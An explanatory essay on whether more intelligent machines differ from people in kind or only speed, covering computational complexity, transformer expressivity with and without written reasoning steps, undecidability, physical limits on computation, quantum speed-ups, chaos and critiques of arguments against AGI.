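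Most of the arguments about AI don't need the hypothesis. Särelä and Adams's appeal to NP-hardness and the limit for Max-Cut need only P ≠ NP, and the theorem about n-by-n chess needs no assumption. Only the looser claims, which treat "NP-hard" as meaning "exponential", need something like the hypothesis. Naam, for instance, called the travelling-salesman problem exponential, at least for exact answers. This was already false for a flat map when he wrote it, and though it may be true for arbitrary distances, nobody has proved it.

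The new algorithms don't threaten encryption for now, although breaking a cipher can be written as a satisfiability problem. A formula for a 128-bit cipher has thousands of variables, because every intermediate step of the calculation needs some. With 10,000 variables, a satisfiability algorithm's exponent would have to be about 1.3% of the number of variables to match trying every key, and the October bounds are far above that. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result doesn't threaten security at present, but that future extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

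## Whether a more intelligent machine differs in kind or only in speed

A better algorithm can improve performance as much as decades of growth in computing power. But once somebody has written it down, any general-purpose computer can run it, and so can a person with enough paper and time. Some people conclude that no machine could ever be more than a faster version of us.

### What universality covers

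In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. A rule might be "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Turing showed that one such machine can simulate any other. It takes the other machine's table as part of its input, looks up the rule for each step and carries it out. This property is called universality, and every general-purpose computer has it, apart from limits on memory. A person with a pencil and paper has it too, because looking up a rule and writing a symbol requires no special skill.

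The speed of a computation does not change its result. A language model that uses a trillion weights performs about two trillion operations for each token it writes. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 63,000 years per token, but would produce the same token as the data centre.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper always have. If we lack something else, part of the world has no explanation we could grasp, and he considers that idea no better than belief in the supernatural. On this view, machines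 could exceed people only in speed and memory.

Turing's theorem guarantees that a person can carry out any algorithm they are given, but not that they can find the algorithm or understand what it does. For example, the person writing out the language model's tokens might be answering questions in a language they can't read. So Deutsch's claim about explanations is a conjecture, though a serious one, since nobody has produced an explanation that people provably can't understand.

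### Bostrom's three forms

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

He argues for the last one partly by comparing people with animals. Chimpanzees lack complex language, and it is hard to believe that more chimpanzees, or faster ones, would make up for that. Marcus Hutter's 2012 essay *Can Intelligence Explode?* makes a similar comparison with dogs, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Deutsch can accept both examples because he thinks people have crossed a threshold that other animals haven't, but he thinks there is no higher one.

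Collectives of machines might work better than collectives of people. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI can be copied together with everything it remembers, and that identical copies can share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights, while people have to put what they know into words. But they also report Neil Lawrence's argument that this slow way of communicating forces people to form deep, compact ideas about the world, and that machines with faster connections may never need to.

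Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less than it seems. Bostrom says each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and that people belong in the same group if they can build any of them. In the very long run, then, all of these minds can achieve the same things. Bostrom distinguishes them by what they can do directly, within a limited time.

### A thousand years against an hour

Could an average mathematician do in a thousand years what a great one does in an hour? At 2,000 working hours a year, the average mathematician would have two million times as long.

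Suppose a proof is a chain of steps, with ten plausible moves at each step, and nobody can tell whether a chain works until it is complete. A great mathematician's judgement narrows the ten moves to two, while an average mathematician has to try all ten. For a nine-step proof, the average mathematician has 5⁹, or about two million, times as many chains to try, and so would have to work about two million times faster to keep up. For a fifteen-step proof, the ratio is about 30 billion, and even at that speed the average mathematician would need almost two years to do what the great one does in an hour.

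This is technically a difference in speed, since the average mathematician would eventually find the proof. But the difference grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so no fixed speed-up can make up for it. That is a good reason to treat quality as separate from speed, even if universality is true.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the average mathematician learns nothing in a thousand years. If practice improved their judgement enough to narrow ten moves to three, the ratio for fifteen steps would fall from 30 billion to 438, and they would need about eleven weeks.

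History gives some support to both sides. For about 2,000 years, mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. In a post on Computational Complexity, William Gasarch, citing a book by David Richeson, says that for much of that time people knew it couldn't be done but had no notion of what a proof of impossibility would look like. Able people worked for centuries without the idea they needed, but people did eventually find it, and Pierre Wantzel published a proof in 1837.

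The AI proofs of October 2026 are a newer test. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of heavy computing for each problem solved. This result doesn't show whether the model thinks better or only faster, because a computer does a vast number of steps in three hours. The effort to understand one of the proofs is better evidence. Dana Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost impossible to read without AI help, and described its central construction as alien. Within about three weeks, after working through it with colleagues and an AI model, she was giving talks that explained it to other theorists. So far, Deutsch seems to be right that people can understand what machines discover, though they might not have discovered it themselves.

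Understanding a proof also takes more than following it. One Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could check every step in about 24 working years without learning why the hypothesis is true.

### Speeding up a whole society

*Can Intelligence Explode?* examines what would increase if computers became faster and faster. It describes a hypothetical society of intelligent programs (the insiders) living in a simulated world and watched by ordinary people (the outsiders). What increases depends on how the extra computing power is used.

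| What speeds up or grows | For the insiders | For the outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The whole simulated world | Only the outside world seems to change, by slowing down | The society becomes too fast to follow |
| One agent, but not its surroundings | The agent can think more about each observation, but gets less new information per thought | The agent makes better decisions in the same time |
| The surroundings, but not the agent | The agent is better informed, but has less time to think | Its decisions are better informed |
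| The number of inhabitants | No individual becomes more intelligent | The society may invent more each year |

Suppose the whole simulated world runs a thousand times as fast as ours. An insider who sends us a question and gets an answer the next day has waited nearly three years for it. We would seem slow to the insiders, but not stupid. We could record their debates and replay them at normal speed, but the recordings from one of our years would take a thousand years to watch. All of this could be true even if no insider were more intelligent than a person.

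Eventually the outsiders might be unable to detect any intelligence. A society that stores information efficiently will compress it, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The essay concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, since the insiders would notice nothing unusual and the outsiders would see only noise.

It also considers the case in which intelligence has a ceiling, as it does in a world where the only activity is chess. Minds that have reached the ceiling can differ only in their speed and in the information they have. If people were already close to that ceiling, which Hutter doubts, they could understand the recordings by playing them in slow motion.

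### When design changes what a machine can solve

Universality applies only to machines that can keep working for as long as a problem requires. Some machines can't, and their design matters a great deal.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, all positions gather information from other positions at the same time. After the last layer, the model produces one token. This is a single pass, and it has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

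Theorists compare a single pass to a circuit, a network of simple components called gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of these are true". Such circuits can sort lists and multiply whole numbers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, with realistic numerical precision, a transformer answering in a single pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

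#### Following a ball under five cups

A ball is under the first of five cups, and somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls this kind of task state tracking and notes that it can also arise when a model follows a program or a game of chess.

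The task is easy with two cups because only one swap is possible, so the ball's position depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A circuit in TC⁰ can count all the swaps at once. With five cups, the order of the swaps also matters. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 5 takes it to position 5, but the same swaps in reverse order take it to position 2. *M²RNN* (2026) explains that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size.

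The logarithm comes from a shortcut that merges each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merges those rearrangements in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. A transformer's number of layers is fixed, so this shortcut fails for long enough sequences. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most theorists believe, every other single-pass method fails too.

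However, if each round took two layers, a transformer with 100 layers could in principle follow 2⁵⁰ swaps, far more than would fit in any prompt. In practice, models fail after far fewer swaps because training doesn't find the shortcut. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that transformers that had to combine rearrangements of five objects without writing anything down were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

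#### What written steps add

The task becomes easy if the model is allowed to write the ball's position after every swap. It then needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap to produce each new token. The text serves as memory, and each pass adds one more operation to the sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much these steps help. The table combines its results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

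| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | The five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

To prove the results in the last two rows, theorists show how a transformer can imitate Turing's machine. The transformer has no tape, so for each step of the machine it writes one token, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then looks back to the last time the machine was on that square and reads the symbol written there.

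The results in the table concern idealised transformers. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. Some of the proofs also use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. A 2026 result in the survey removes the need for this simplification when the number of steps is unlimited.

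Nobody has proved that the extra steps are needed either, because it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P. If the two differ, as theorists believe, then a model that has to answer at once differs in kind from the same model with room to write out intermediate steps. A faster chip wouldn't help the first model with the cups, because it would only give the same wrong answer sooner. Once a machine can write as much as it needs, it is universal, and further changes in design can affect only how efficiently it works and what it learns.

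### The claim that language models must fail at costly tasks

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much harsher conclusion. They calculate that a model reading N tokens performs about N² × d operations to produce the next one, where d is how many numbers represent each token. A small model they tested performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whatever the question was. They infer that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

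The argument is right that no machine can do a calculation in fewer operations than the calculation needs. But N² × d is the number of operations for one token, and a model can write many. One example in the argument is listing every string of a given length. There are 1,024 strings of ten letters made from A and B, and a model that lists them performs a new pass for every token. According to the argument, a model can't work out how many such strings there are either, but that takes only nine multiplications.

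Their other examples have problems even for a single token. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens. The square of that is 400 million, while the school method of multiplying the matrices takes about a million multiplications. The model therefore has more than enough operations, unless the prompt defines the matrices with a short formula instead of listing them. There are also faster methods than the school one.

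Sikka and Sikka say that checking whether a round trip of 20 towns is the shortest means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A method from the 1960s needs about 400 million steps, because it keeps only the shortest route so far for each set of towns visited and each final town. That is far fewer than the 109 billion operations their small model performs on 17 tokens.

A model may still be unable to solve these problems in one pass, even if it performs far more operations than they require, because too few of those operations happen in sequence. For example, tracking five cups through a thousand swaps takes only a thousand simple steps, but a single pass with billions of operations may fail to do it.

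Sikka and Sikka doubt that models which reason in writing escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that the model still does the same amount of computation for each token, while a single step of the task may need more. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction gets around this, because any algorithm can be broken into steps small enough for one token. The second is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, and this is a real limit. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and over a million with twenty. But any person or computer that has to list the moves has the same problem.

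Tools also change the practical limits. A model can write a short program that prints all the moves of the puzzle, or one that multiplies matrices, and have an ordinary computer run it, so the model needs to get only a few lines right. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. Their advice to take care with tasks that demand accuracy is sensible, but their theorem doesn't show which tasks those are.

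### Stored knowledge as advice

The great mathematician may bring twenty years of study to that hour and can use the results at once. A language model also does most of its work in advance, during training, and then uses the same weights for every question.

Complexity theorists have a formal version of such help, which they call advice. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it also receives an advice string of polynomial length. The string may depend on the size of the instance but must be the same for all instances of that size. There is no limit on how long the advice takes to produce, and it need not even be computable. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that transformers with just two layers and polynomially many written steps can express everything in P/poly, since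 their weights can contain the advice.

Lance Fortnow's post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) compares a model's trained weights to advice. Fortnow had thought of advice as a technicality that rarely helped, but he says AI has shown advice to be far more powerful than he expected. A reader objects that advice is made for one problem and one size of instance, while a trained model uses the same stored knowledge for all problems and sizes and can write new programs. The criticism is fair, but the theory still shows what work done in advance can replace.

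Advice can replace random coin tosses, for example. Suppose a program tosses coins, and its chance of error on each instance of n bits is below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such instances, so on average a random series of tosses gives a wrong answer on fewer than one of them. Some series must therefore give the right answer on all of them, and if the advice contains that series, the program doesn't need to toss coins.

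Advice can also substitute for a method that nobody has found yet. Klaus Reinhardt and Eric Allender used advice to single out one route in a network of one-way streets for a program with very little memory. Computational Complexity reports that in November 2026 William Hoza showed how a program with equally little memory can compute the advice itself.

But a short advice string can't replace computation in general. There are about a million instances of 20 bits, so there are 2 to the power of about a million ways to assign a yes or no to each. With an advice string of 8,000 bits, any given program can solve at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of these problems. That leaves out almost all of them, and the program can solve only problems with some structure. A table that stores every answer works for any problem, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the instance.

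Finding a natural problem that advice can't make easy is much harder. In October 2026 Aaronson still listed as open the basic question of whether some problem in NEXP lies outside P/poly. In November *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), whose subtitle describes its lower bounds as unconditional, concluded that a problem in NE, a subclass of NEXP, needs circuits with more than 2ⁿ/(2n) gates for infinitely many input sizes n. At n = 100 that expression is about 6 × 10²⁷. Planning for two agents with separate observations is as hard as any problem in NEXP, so no polynomial amount of stored knowledge can make it easy in every case.

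It is still not known whether satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time with the help of polynomial-length advice. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if it can, a whole series of larger complexity classes would be the same, which few theorists believe. A proof that it can't would also prove that P and NP are different.

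## Limits from logic, physics and unpredictability

An advice string can contain answers that no program could work out, however long it ran. Some questions have no general method for answering them, so extra computing power does not help.

### What no program can always decide

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Checker. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if Checker predicts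 that it won't, so Checker is wrong either way.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to decide. Programmers often prove that their programs stop. Other cases are much harder. A program could try all positive whole numbers a, b and c with every power n above 2, and stop only if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. A working Checker would have settled it, along with every other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute.

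Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no scanner can correctly tell for every program whether it will ever delete a user's files. Given any program P that has no access to the files, a programmer could write a new program that runs P and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files if and only if P stops, so a perfect scanner would solve the halting problem.

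Yampolskiy counts Rice's theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement, because an AI that searched through arbitrary programs for a better successor couldn't reliably test which ones were intelligent. He accepts that the theorem doesn't apply in this way to programs designed for a purpose. This exception is large, since engineers can stick to designs they know how to analyse and test whatever they can't. Tests leave some doubt, which is a bigger problem for guaranteeing safety than for building a better program.

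Yampolskiy also sketches a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along. The proof holds only if we disregard how long the program takes. By the same reasoning, a student who could learn calculus in a year can already solve calculus problems, but after that year each problem takes minutes.

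#### Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some statement about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. Nearly the same result follows quickly from the halting problem. Suppose some axioms prove only true statements and can settle whether any given program stops. A computer could then check all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled whether the program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so there must be a program that runs forever but that the axioms can't prove runs forever. Gödel also proved, in his second theorem, that axioms of the kind he described can't prove their own consistency.

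As Ganguly (2025) points out in *Dual Computational Horizons*, computing power doesn't help here. But the theorems only rule out an agent having a single set of axioms that settles everything. A stronger set may settle a statement that a weaker one leaves open, although the weaker set can't be used to show that the stronger one is safe. If a program could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning, the theorems limit the mathematician too. In practice the limit seems distant, since AI systems proved a long list of famous conjectures in 2026 from the usual axioms.

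### Why a very general predictor can't be simple

Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI relies, is simple and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no program can be both simple and nearly as general.

A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Anyone can defeat a predictor by running it and writing down the opposite of each guess. A program can generate this sequence by combining the predictor with a short instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits, and a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must itself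 contain about 1,000 bits. Letting the predictor toss coins doesn't help, because somebody can still build a sequence on which it does no better than chance.

Predictors this general do exist, and they need be only slightly more complex than the sequences they learn, but we can't prove which programs are the strongest ones. Suppose some axioms could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of up to a million bits. A search program could go through all proofs until it found this one, then print the predictor. The search program needs only the axioms, which might take a few thousand bits, and the number one million, which takes 20. It would therefore describe the predictor in a few thousand bits, which is impossible because the predictor's shortest description has about a million, so the axioms can't yield such a proof. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at around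 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The theorem concerns what a predictor must contain before it sees any data, and a short program can still learn to repeat a pattern of a billion digits. The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. One fixed, simple predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth digit can be produced by some program in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, though it needs an enormous amount of computing. So the theorem doesn't show that a simple learning rule is inadequate for the physical world. The flipping trick matters more in contests, because an opponent with a copy of an agent's program can run it and do whatever the agent doesn't expect.

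### How much computing physics allows

Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become one, so if a memory cell ends up at 0 whatever it held before, the difference between its possible earlier states must be preserved elsewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules.

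Today's hardware uses far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips performs 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second. Each operation uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 50 million times that minimum. If an operation erases 200 bits, energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of 250,000. At the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), that would take about 37 years.

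Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Flipping a bit loses no information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of steps that lose none. Such a computer would have no minimum energy use per step, though it would still need energy to erase its errors.

Even that computer has a maximum speed, set by its energy. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from the quantum mechanical result that a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one becomes slower. One kilogram of matter contains mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰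 operations a second.

No one could build this machine with any known technology. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

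#### Years to the ceiling

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million times that of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total is about 3.4 × 10²² operations a second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, it would reach various ceilings as follows.

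| Ceiling | Operations per second | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, at Landauer's cost for 200 bits per operation | 3 × 10³⁵ | 33 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 44 |
| One kilogram, all its energy used | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 71 |
| The mass of the Earth, all its energy used | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 133 |

The answers depend little on the starting figure, since a 2.5-fold error shifts them by one year. They depend more on the growth rate. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the average since 2022 according to Stanford HAI, the world's AI hardware would match the third ceiling in 54 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that chip performance doubles every 2.3 years. At that rate, a single Rubin chip would take about 260 years, if it weighs a kilogram.

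The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which get more from each operation. This ceiling doesn't limit them, so effective compute could keep growing after hardware stops improving.

Cost will probably slow the growth of hardware long before physics does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending must rise by two thirds a year for total computing to grow 2.5-fold annually. Spending would then pass the present output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in a little over nine years, which can't happen unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions in any finite system to turn fast growth into an S-curve, but say that nobody knows when this will happen to AI.

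Even a one-kilogram computer running at the physical limit would make little progress on problems where the number of operations grows exponentially with size. It could perform 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations in a year. If testing one selection took a single operation, the packing program that tries every selection could handle up to 193 items in that time.

### Whether physics offers a shortcut

Lloyd's limit is on the number of operations, so a machine that needed exponentially fewer of them could get around it. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* examines many proposals for such machines. One of the simplest uses soap film to find the shortest road network connecting several towns, with junctions allowed anywhere. This problem is NP-hard. According to computing folklore, you can solve it at once by dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, because the soap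 film settles into the shape with the least energy.

Aaronson bought the plates and tried it. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the shortest network, but with more it often didn't. The same pegs could also give different networks on different tries. A film can get stuck in a shape that is better than all similar shapes but not the best, as a rock can lodge in a crevice above the valley floor. He expects that an artificial protein built to represent a difficult formula would get stuck in the same way.

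#### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum computer is a more serious candidate. Describing the state of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n ordinary bits. The machine can easily spread the amplitude over every possible solution at once. But measuring it reveals only one of them, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, so without further work the result is a random guess. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time algorithm that does this for factoring whole numbers, using a repeating pattern hidden in the problem. But factoring is probably not NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm doesn't give a fast method for every problem in NP.

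Some problems have no pattern to exploit, such as finding one prize hidden in N closed boxes. An ordinary search opens half of them on average. In Lov Grover's quantum method, every box starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and each step initially adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the box with the prize. After roughly √N steps, that amplitude is close to 1. With a million boxes, this takes about 785 steps instead of an average of 500,000.

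Bennett and three colleagues had already proved that no quantum method can find a prize hidden in one of N boxes in far fewer than √N looks. They imagined running any such method with every box empty, finding the box it examined least, and then putting the prize there. Amplitudes change too slowly for the method to detect the prize much sooner. For a formula with n variables, quantum trial and error therefore still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. This doubles the manageable number of variables compared with classical trial and error, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

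The proof covers only methods that ignore the structure of the problem, and real formulas have structure. No one knows whether a quantum computer could use that structure to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. One attempt, the quantum adiabatic algorithm, starts the machine in a lowest-energy state that is easy to prepare, then slowly changes the machine until its lowest-energy state encodes the solution. Theorists have constructed some formulas that the algorithm solves exponentially faster than a standard classical method, and others on which its usual version takes exponential time.

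Genewein and colleagues list the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture among the results that AI proved in 2026, with a version in Lean. It implies that, for most possible inputs, an ordinary computer can approximate a quantum algorithm's answer with only polynomially more queries to the data. Exponential reductions in queries, like those behind Shor's algorithm, therefore require inputs with unusual structure. Quantum computers also can't solve the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though very slowly.

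Time travel would help more. A program could receive a candidate solution from its own future, send it back unchanged if it is correct, and otherwise send back the next candidate on the list. If a solution exists, the only consistent history is one in which the program receives a solution. Aaronson and a colleague proved that computers able to send data back in time in this way could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, but no problems outside it.

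Aaronson treats such results as a reason to doubt the physics. He suggests that the hardness of NP-complete problems might one day have the same standing as the rule that no signal travels faster than light. He proposes this as a guide to which theories to take seriously, and nobody has derived it from known laws. It would not stop an agent from finding a better ordinary algorithm.

### Forecasts in a chaotic world

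An agent may know the exact laws of a system and have plenty of computing power, and still be unable to predict the system for long. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement is wrong by ε, the forecast is wrong by about ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

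T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε)

The time over which a forecast stays useful grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and a temperature forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8 degrees. If the initial error is 1 degree, the forecast becomes useless after six days, and halving that error adds only two more days.

| Error at the start | Useful forecast |
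|---|---|
| 1 degree | 6 days |
| 0.1 degrees | 13 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 26 days |
| 0.000001 degrees | 46 days |

If instruments became ten times as precise every year, the forecast horizon would lengthen by less than a week a year. A forecast for one year ahead would require a starting error of about 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees, which no thermometer could measure. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

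Many tasks don't need such forecasts. A climate scientist can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any day of either month. A pilot in turbulent air only has to look ahead as far as the next correction. Chaos is therefore much less of a limit for an agent that can keep watching and adjusting than for one that makes a detailed plan years in advance and leaves it to run.

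Ganguly combines chaos with the halting problem to argue that no agent can calculate its own forecast horizon for every chaotic system. Like Turing's theorem, the argument rules out only a method that works in every case. Weather services can still estimate their horizon well enough by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

#### Experiments that can't be hurried

An agent that can't predict a result has to wait for it. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers need to observe patients for five years. Suppose a project requires a year of human thinking and this trial. An agent that thinks a million times as fast as a person would finish in five years and half a minute instead of six years.

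Intelligence helps more by reducing the number of trials. If people would need four five-year trials in a row to find the right drug, a better scientist who finds it on the first try cuts the total from 20 years to five. Running trials side by side also saves time, and researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as a change in blood pressure, instead of waiting for the slow result. But they first have to establish that the sign is reliable, which may also take a slow trial.

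Analysis also can't extract more information from an experiment than its data contains. Estimating the share of people who react badly to a drug to within one percentage point can take almost 10,000 participants, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many. A cleverer design may need fewer people.

### The claim that minds can't be modelled

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe think unpredictability rules out AGI altogether. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper dated 9 October, defend it against critics. Their argument has four steps:

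1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving and depend on context, and the set of states they can be in keeps changing.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can do only what mathematical models describe.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

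The technical core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The money grows by an average of 5% a round, so the average over all possible players who start with $100 is about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds, loses half, and ends up with 52 cents. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic throughout, so the data a machine learns from never comes from the same source as the situations it will meet later. If they are right, a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in those situations.

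Some critics reply that the brain is a physical system, and that a quantum computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is entirely physical, but call the claim about quantum computers a conjecture. They add that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Their point about measurement is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle, since nobody has a practical way to do that.

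But AGI doesn't require such a copy. Aircraft designers needed a theory of lift, not a model of a bird. The fourth step follows only if matching an ability requires modelling the whole system that has it. Landgrebe and Smith support this premise by pointing out that damaging part of the brain, or disturbing it with a drug, impairs thinking. That shows a brain needs its parts, just as a bird needs its feathers, but it isn't evidence about other designs.

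Landgrebe and Smith's point about shifting data is the stronger one, because machines do fail in situations unlike their training. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that failure is certain. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond well to non-ergodic situations without preparation. People do this without a complete model of the world, so coping with change doesn't require one. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computer can do what people do instead, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that.

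They also predict that machines won't be able to handle sequences of text that are absent from their training data. But three days before the paper's date, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that no training data could have contained.

In part of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith attack the test scores that people cite as evidence for AGI. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, all from a well-known programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust that test, but some of the flaws lower the models' scores, because correct solutions are marked wrong. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flaws in the tests can't prove their thesis.

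Their remaining argument is that no training data could ever exist for the practical skills people use without thinking. But a robot can produce its own data by practising, and experiments will have to show how far that can take it. The unpredictable environment is a problem for people too, who forecast next month's weather no better than a machine does.
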